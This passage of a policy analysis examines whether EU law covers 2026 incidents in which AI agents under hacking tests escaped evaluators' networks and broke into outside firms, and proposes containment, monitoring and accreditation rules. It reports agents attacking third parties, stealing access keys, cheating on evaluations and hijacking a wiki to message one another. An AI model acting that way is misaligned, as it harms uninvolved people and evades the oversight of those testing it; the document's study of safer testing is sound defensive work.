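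The exception probably doesn't cover a test that reached outside firms by mistake. That would be an odd result for the firms, because the Act would cover a carefully planned trial with willing participants but not an uncontrolled break-in. If the exception doesn't apply, the case for applying the Act has to rest mostly on providers' duties.

### From pre-training to retirement

The Commission interprets those duties broadly. It told Tech Policy Press that providers must assess and reduce an advanced model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

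The Act partly supports this view. The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires providers to address risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. A lab must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. These provisions would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release.

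Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as "product legislation" and said that using the powers on unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach.

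The two positions conflict less than they seem to when a model eventually goes on sale. LawAI mentions authors who think that a lab planning to sell a model in the EU must follow the rules throughout the model's development, although regulators can't enforce them until it is launched. On that view, the lab's duties still apply if an accident happens a week before release. The positions conflict much more when a model never goes on sale.

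| Model under test | Example from 2026 | On the Commission's view | On a narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | GPT-5.6 Sol, if its release on 9 July included the EU | Covered | Covered, because the exclusion ends at release |
| Released later | A pre-release version tested by an evaluator | Covered from the start of pre-training | The test is excluded |
| Never released | OpenAI's internal model in the Hugging Face intrusion | Unclear | Not covered |

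The Commission's guidelines partly address the case in the last row. They treat everything a lab develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI built its internal model from the same run as a product it sells in the EU, the Commission could argue that the internal model was a version of that product. OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether it did. It would still be hard to apply the Act to a model from a separate run.

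Reducing a model's safeguards for a test doesn't exempt the lab from the Act. LawAI points out that the Act requires adversarial testing, and that the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for complying with the Act, calls for labs to report what a model can do when testers bring out its full capabilities. A lab can hardly argue that using these expected methods puts a test outside the Act.

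### What counts as a serious incident?

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
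- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident" mentions only AI systems, because legislators didn't adapt it when they added the section on models. Copying a small firm's database doesn't injure anyone or shut down a power grid. LawAI says that "property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude a database. On that reading, the Hugging Face intrusion wouldn't count either, although the agents gained full control of one of the company's servers.

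The result that concerns fundamental rights may fit some of Irregular's tests better than it fits what happened at Hugging Face, where LawAI sees no serious enough breach of such rights on the public record. In Irregular's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 read private chats and downloaded the email addresses of all of a website's users, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. If some of those users were in the EU, Anthropic may have had something to report. However, besides the loss of privacy, somebody must have breached a duty under EU law, and that might turn out to be the hacked firm, for its weak security.

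### The Commission's wider reading

The Commission has tried to fix the mismatch by interpretation. Paragraph 103 of its guidelines extends the reporting duty to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Its examples include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a person or the model itself copies the model's weights out of the lab.

It is unclear whether "related to the model" includes attacks *by* the model. LawAI argues that the "self" in self-exfiltration shows that a model can be the attacker. That is right, but the victim of self-exfiltration is still the lab that loses its weights, so the example doesn't establish that a lab must report an attack on a third party's database. The paragraph's two stated reasons also support different readings. The duty to protect the model from theft suggests attacks on the lab, while the duty to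 assess systemic risks suggests a broader reading, because those risks include a model's ability to attack others.

The Code of Practice is clearer. Measure 9.3 of its safety and security commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) requires signatories to report if their model's involvement "(directly or indirectly) led to" a serious cybersecurity breach. That wording doesn't depend on whose computer the model broke into. It also makes it harder to leave an internal model out of a report when it worked alongside a released one. LawAI argues that GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face intrusion was enough to require reporting on the internal model too, because a report that omitted the main attacker would hardly contain the relevant information.

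The Code also gives signatories between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the Code covered Gemini's break-ins, Google, which learned of them in late July, would have had to report them by mid-August at the latest. The public doesn't know whether Google told the AI Office before it told the press.

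Neither the guidelines nor the Code is binding law. The guidelines state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Code is voluntary. Both still matter in practice because the Commission, which alone enforces these rules, has said it will follow the guidelines. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies and, according to the guidelines, may get more requests for information.

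The meaning of "serious" remains unclear because the guidelines don't specify how much damage a breach has to do or whether a near miss counts. A lab could accept that attacks by its models are reportable and still decide that guessing a password on a small company's website wasn't serious enough to report.

### What OpenAI reported and what it didn't

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. It did not report the RubyGems attack in May, and it hasn't said whether it reported the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. Soares says the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems attack, while LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain why it didn't.

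In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when OpenAI filed it. The filing date matters because the incident happened in the spring, but OpenAI didn't confirm it publicly until 5 September, after outside researchers had found the posts.

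OpenAI's choice to report the wiki but not the RubyGems attack doesn't follow the wording of the law very well. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither of the main categories in the Code, security breaches and serious harm. The RubyGems attack looks much more like a security breach, since the agents ran code on another organisation's servers and tried to steal access keys.

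The same article offers a possible explanation. OpenAI followed its usual security incident procedure for Hugging Face, but treated the wiki incident as misalignment. If a lab's security staff prepare its reports to regulators, the lab could easily miss the deadline for an incident that goes to its alignment researchers instead. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that this happened, but the problem would be simple for a lab to fix.

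The record is decent evidence that the Act gets some information to regulators. The AI Office received a report on the Hugging Face intrusion, which California's officials thought didn't meet their state's threshold. Still, one company's decision to report doesn't prove that the Act required a report, especially when the company had already disclosed the intrusion publicly. The RubyGems case is more informative because nobody outside OpenAI knew who was responsible until September.

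LawAI suggests that the AI Office amend its guidelines to state that attacks by models count, and that near misses count when they reveal a materially higher systemic risk. The AI Office could do this quickly, without new legislation. For models that a lab only uses internally, LawAI proposes a duty to report incidents with a substantial effect in the EU, but it isn't sure that the Act can be read to impose one. If it can't, only the legislature could close that gap.

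LawAI also proposes rewarding companies that report everything by treating them as acting in good faith. The Commission already accepts that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this principle hasn't yet been tested in practice.

### Powers since 2 August 2026

The duties on providers have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only engage with labs informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a lab to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or make the lab withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

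The known break-ins from Irregular's tests and at Hugging Face all happened before the start date. Under its guidelines, the Commission will use fines against providers who were not fully compliant on 2 August. That would probably include a lab that still hadn't filed a required report by then. The Commission would find it harder to fine a lab for a careless test that ended in July, unless it could show that the lab's risk assessment was still inadequate in August.

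The power to take a model off the market is also of little use when the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He thinks regulators should spell out what they could require in advance, perhaps including limits on internet access until a lab has fixed its safety problems. Such limits would be more useful than a recall for hacking tests.

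### Has the Commission opened an investigation?

As of 6 December, the EU AI Act had not reached a model that was still being tested. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October.

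The AI Office sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, the requests cover outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Constantin notes that Virkkunen didn't name OpenAI or Anthropic.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. The companies have not answered that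 question publicly.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Unlike in a case about reporting, the Commission wouldn't have to prove that a hacked database was a serious incident. It could argue that a lab with products on the EU market failed to consider what its models might do during development, a stage that Article 55 mentions explicitly. The lab would answer that Article 2(8) excludes this kind of work. If the Commission imposed a fine, the Court of Justice might have to decide which article prevails.

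The inquiry into Anthropic matters particularly for the outside firms because it is the only known inquiry by a regulator into break-ins from Irregular's network. Press reports don't mention plans for similar inquiries into Google or Meta, whose models got out through the same network.

### Evaluators and the hacked firms

The Act doesn't require an evaluator such as Irregular to report incidents. Irregular doesn't place models on the market, so it isn't a provider. It might count as a "deployer", a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, but the Act covers deployers outside the EU only if someone uses the system's output in the EU. Most of the duties on deployers concern high-risk uses such as hiring.

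The Code affects evaluators only indirectly. It requires signatories to provide a clear channel through which third parties can report incidents to them, and an evaluator or a hacked firm could use it. According to the guidelines, outside evaluation is still developing and its methods may be inconsistent. The AI Office says it may develop a common approach, but this is not yet a rule on how to close off a test network.

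Other EU laws still apply when the Act's testing exclusion covers a model. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as it stood at the time of the incidents, an organisation that held personal data had 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify its data-protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people was high, the organisation also had to tell them. If the booking company had been French, it would have had these duties after a model copied its customers' records.

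The lab would not normally have had those duties, because another company held the customers' data. But it might have acquired some data-protection duties of its own by keeping transcripts that contained strangers' chats or addresses. Whether the GDPR applied to an American lab in that position would depend on the lab's European operations and on how the storage related to them.

The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, similarly requires medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health care and cloud computing, to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These duties fall on the organisation under attack, and many small firms are exempt.

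Neither law would have required Anthropic or Irregular to call a firm whose systems Claude had entered, and the firm's own deadlines wouldn't have started until it found out.

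## Who checks the evaluators, and what would make the tests safer?

In summer 2026 the labs that hired Irregular were the main check on its work, and for about six months none of them noticed that its network was open. Since then Anthropic, UK AISI and the Australian government have set out precautions that would probably have prevented most of the break-ins. Almost all of this guidance is voluntary, and evaluators mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed it.

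### What oversight did Irregular have?

A lab could have inspected Irregular's network or written strict conditions into the contract. The contracts are private, but OpenAI's response suggests they relied a good deal on trust. On 4 August OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky outside tests, agrees on their scope and decides whether to allow internet access. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop a run and whom to notify. That list includes nearly everything that went wrong, although promising a review doesn't prove that OpenAI had no rules on these points.

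Neither OpenAI nor Irregular mentions a licence, accreditation or outside inspection in its account of the incidents. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) proposed in November that the UK Accreditation Service could certify firms that test AI models. Their proposal suggests that British evaluators could not already get such a certificate.

Some voluntary guidance existed. In May, security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on AI agents, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) addresses organisations adding agents to their own IT systems, not hacking tests. UK AISI had released tools for building sandboxes in 2025. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* says researchers had written comparatively little about how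 to assess evaluations.

Fear of losing business might have been a stronger check, but the incidents don't seem to have hurt Irregular's business much. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported in September that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading the new funding round. Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI, whose models Irregular tests. Investors may have decided that Irregular had fixed the fault, or that the labs have few other evaluators to turn to. Demand is also growing, with Anthropic and OpenAI expanding their work with outside evaluators despite doubts about the field's science and independence (Huo, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

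### One evaluator, four labs

When labs share an evaluator, accidents are rarer but affect more labs at once. Suppose that any evaluator has a 5% chance of leaving a network open in a given year, and that errors are independent. If four labs each hire a different evaluator, the chance that at least one lab is affected is about 19%, and the chance that all four are affected is about 1 in 160,000. If they share one evaluator, both chances are 5%.

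Sharing one evaluator has an advantage once somebody finds a fault. Irregular could repair its network and warn its other customers within days of hearing from Anthropic, whereas four separate evaluators might each have kept making the same mistake. But the warning depended on Anthropic searching its transcripts and on Irregular passing on the news. Irregular has since called for clearer ways to share information between organisations, and for agreeing in advance on terms for handing over transcripts if something goes wrong. Labs could write both into their contracts, along with a right to have a second evaluator inspect the first one's network.

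Reviews are also becoming concentrated in one organization, METR. It investigated OpenAI's agents and agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents, and UK AISI said in August that it intended to use METR as well. METR may well be the best choice for each review, but a gap in its methods would affect all three.

### Who answers for UK AISI?

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister answers to Parliament for what it does, while Irregular has no comparable accountability. But Parliament mostly asks questions after something has gone wrong, and the institute's summary of its incident mentions no outside check of the test before it began.

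On 21 July, UK AISI published a finding that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, and four days later it started the test that went wrong. An outsider might have questioned the timing.

UK AISI handled the aftermath better than Irregular did. Before publishing anything, it told GitHub what the agents had done, and it worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* contrasts the two disclosures. UK AISI named the models, counted the incidents, gave detection times and committed to an independent review, while Irregular gave no total and used terms such as "a handful".

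UK AISI is a public body, but it isn't fully independent of the labs because it has no legal power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how fragile its access is. In September the White House asked labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days. This gives the institute a reason to avoid offending anyone, but it doesn't seem to have held back so far. Days after news of the White House's request broke, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

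### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic paused the hacking tests that outside organisations run on its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own, and had restarted both by 31 August. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows internally. Anthropic also checked its recent in-house tests and found misconfigurations that its models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere, so such mistakes are evidently not limited to small contractors.

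UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, supported the work.

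Irregular's response is harder to judge. The company says it has added safeguards, is greatly expanding its manual review of runs and has set up an internal team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the company's post gives no dates, no named people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for checking them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. His criticism seems right. A customer may be able to inspect the new safeguards, but the firms that Irregular's tests harmed can rely only on the company's own account.

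In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg conference that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). His account points to a set-up error more than to the "misunderstanding" that Anthropic described. The quick repair also shows that the fault was harder to find than to fix, since the first known break-in was in January.

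Irregular promised an open white paper on how to run hacking tests securely, including when to allow internet access, and OpenAI said it would contribute. Irregular gave no publication date, and it is unclear whether the paper had appeared by early December.

OpenAI also promised to bring labs, evaluators and national institutes together to agree on shared practices. Governments have encouraged shared practices too, but without making them compulsory. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says these practices could later inform formal standards, but the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on labs. The most specific official guidance is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, two days after Australia released its Medicare review's recommendations.

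### What would a safer test need?

Somebody has to confirm that the network is closed. Anthropic wants the evaluator to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before a series of runs, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape. People would supervise closely, the model would have instructions to stop and report if it got out, and ideally a second sandbox would surround the first. This could expose indirect routes like the ones some models found in Irregular's network, but the evaluator would still be checking its own work. An independent check would require someone who didn't build the network, perhaps an engineer from the lab or from another evaluator.

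Live monitoring can catch what that check misses. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The main difficulty is false alarms. Irregular reported a failure rate of under 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a monitor that caught every bad run but also flagged 1% of the good ones would give staff at least 100 false alarms for each real case. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that a testing company should have solved this problem before offering its services.

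Monitoring is easier in a closed test, where any contact with an outside address breaks the rules. The monitor can check where the traffic goes without judging whether a command looks hostile. That doesn't work when the evaluator has deliberately allowed internet access, so those tests need a narrower list of permitted sites and more human attention.

Invented targets need names that nobody else owns. Irregular says it normally runs a background check on a name, and it now wants to repeat the check before each run because people keep registering new domains. Woodward noted that repeating the check helps only if the real domain appeared after Irregular had designed the test, and Irregular hasn't said whether it did. It would be more reliable to use endings such as .test and .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. Such an address might reveal to the model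 that its target is fake, so an evaluator that wants more realism could instead buy the invented company's domain.

The prompt should also state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Anthropic now tells evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open, which would make the old claim false. A prompt can't block access, though, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

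Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution. This would rule out the impossible tasks that Irregular has sometimes set on purpose. Those tasks show how far a model will go, but they need a sealed network more than any others.

An evaluator also needs rules for stopping a run and telling people about it. The Australian guidance recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. A rehearsal might have exposed the broken quit command in Anthropic's January incident. Anthropic's published practices require a monitor to alert a human and end a run that goes out of scope, but they don't specify who must then call the outside firm, or how soon. The contract could easily specify both, whatever happens to the reporting laws.

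### The US framework that the public can't read

In June, President Trump ordered officials to create a process for reviewing the most capable models before release. The White House presented the process to the large AI companies on 4 August, the day OpenAI disclosed its break-in from Irregular's network, and the companies agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the process.

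According to her sources, a developer can voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework covers closed models (whose weights are not public) that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. Trump's order lets officials classify the benchmarking process and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count. During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees would have limited access.

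This would do little about the problem in Irregular's tests, because it checks models, not the companies that test them. Officials also reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, which would leave out early versions such as the Opus 4.6 model from January. OpenAI's internal model, which it never planned to release, probably wouldn't qualify. The secure environment is the most relevant part, but other evaluators can't adopt its requirements if they can't read them.

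Critics object to the secrecy for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argues that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only tech companies know what they are. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute sees a "de facto licensing regime" being created in secret, and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that outsiders can question its decisions.

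Officials have a reasonable case for keeping some of the review secret. A lab that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do well on them, and some tasks might reveal weaknesses in government systems. Those are reasons to withhold the tasks, but not to keep the public from seeing which models qualify, who gets early access or how officials contain a model during the review.

### Isolation rules, accreditation, internal use and a kill switch

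Most proposals for binding rules address one part of the problem. The table compares how much four of them might have helped in three of the 2026 cases.

| Proposal | Irregular's tests | OpenAI's test and Hugging Face | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum isolation standard | Probably, with an independent check | Perhaps, if it barred a restart after an escape | Only if it limited deliberate internet access |
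| Accreditation of evaluators | Perhaps, with regular inspections | No, because OpenAI tested in-house | Only if it covered public bodies |
| Rules for risky internal use | Only for the lab's share of the work | Probably | No |
| Kill switch | Little, because nobody knew | Only after someone noticed | Little, because staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert |

A minimum isolation standard looks like the most useful of the four. Kate Klonick has also called for security standards in internal testing, and Anthropic's practices could serve as a first draft. The standard could require a closed network by default, a check by someone who didn't build it, and a written reason for any exception. UK AISI already says it will require staff to actively justify internet access. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI's attack capabilities, also told Frenkel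 that testers need better safeguards.

Accreditation would give labs and outside firms some assurance about who is running a test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose it mainly to help British firms win contracts and to secure critical infrastructure, with UK AISI helping to set the requirements. UK AISI runs hacking tests itself, and one of them went badly wrong, so that role would be awkward unless it had to meet the same requirements. Accreditation would also be based on a company's condition on the day of the inspection. Irregular might have passed on its staff and written procedures and still left one network open, so an accreditor would need to inspect live test networks at short notice.

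The UK may have a model for this in ordinary cybersecurity. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) describes a new NCSC scheme for simulated attacks on the country's most critical organisations. If officials can set terms for firms that attack a power company with its consent, they could probably also set terms for firms that let AI models attack simulated companies.

Accreditation and better contracts would not cover a lab that tests its own model. Covering such a lab would require rules on risky private use, which Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has called for. Defining "risky" without regulating every experiment is difficult, but the Australian guidance offers a workable starting point. It concentrates on tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which someone has reduced the model's safeguards. A law could apply only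 when both conditions are met, which would cover OpenAI's ExploitGym test but exclude most ordinary research.

Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill would require AI companies to have a kill switch that can shut down or slow their models. A lab can usually already stop a model running on its own servers, but in Irregular's and UK AISI's tests nobody noticed the problem in time. A kill switch also doesn't remove a malicious package from a public library or close the accounts a model has opened. The bill would be more useful if it also required live monitoring and regular rehearsals, so that staff know when to use the switch.

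### Would stricter rules mean less testing?

The most serious objection is that heavier duties could lead to fewer independent tests. Checks before every run take time, and Irregular already works to tight deadlines. Large evaluators can afford inspections and insurance more easily than new ones. If small evaluators gave up, labs would either test their models themselves or depend even more on the few remaining companies, and accreditation would worsen the problem of labs sharing an evaluator.

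One way to lower the cost of the rules is to limit them to dangerous tests, since an evaluator that asks a chatbot multiple-choice questions doesn't need an inspected network. Public money and shared tools can also help. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several national institutes and independent evaluators already use, and the British government has an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. Evaluators' short deadlines are partly the labs' choice. A rule that applied to every lab would make it easier for an evaluator to ask for more time, because the lab couldn't switch to a competing evaluator that skipped the checks.

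The pauses in 2026 offer some evidence of how much safety measures delay testing. Anthropic resumed outside tests in a little over a month, and UK AISI resumed most of its work in about two. Those delays are significant when labs release models every few months, but much of the time was spent building monitors and controls that both organisations can now reuse. Both have far more money and staff than a typical start-up, so a small evaluator could fare worse.

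The other objection, which UK AISI and Irregular have both raised, is about realism. If a closed test makes a model look less dangerous than it is, the lab might release the model with weak safeguards, which could harm many more people than a test accident.

But an evaluator can allow some access without opening the whole internet. It can supply the tools in advance, copy useful websites into the sandbox or permit downloads from a short list of addresses. UK AISI says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests they are practical. These controls can still fail, as when OpenAI's agents escaped through a narrow connection meant for downloading software. Andrew Schoka, who runs the AI security start-up Hardshell, told Frenkel that testers should consistently overestimate a model's abilities and use several layers of protection.

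Some tests will still need live access. Evaluators running them should at least have to watch every run and explain what a closed test would miss. Anthropic now decides such cases with the evaluator, based on whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. If they can't, a less realistic test seems better, because the people a realistic test would put at risk haven't agreed to it.
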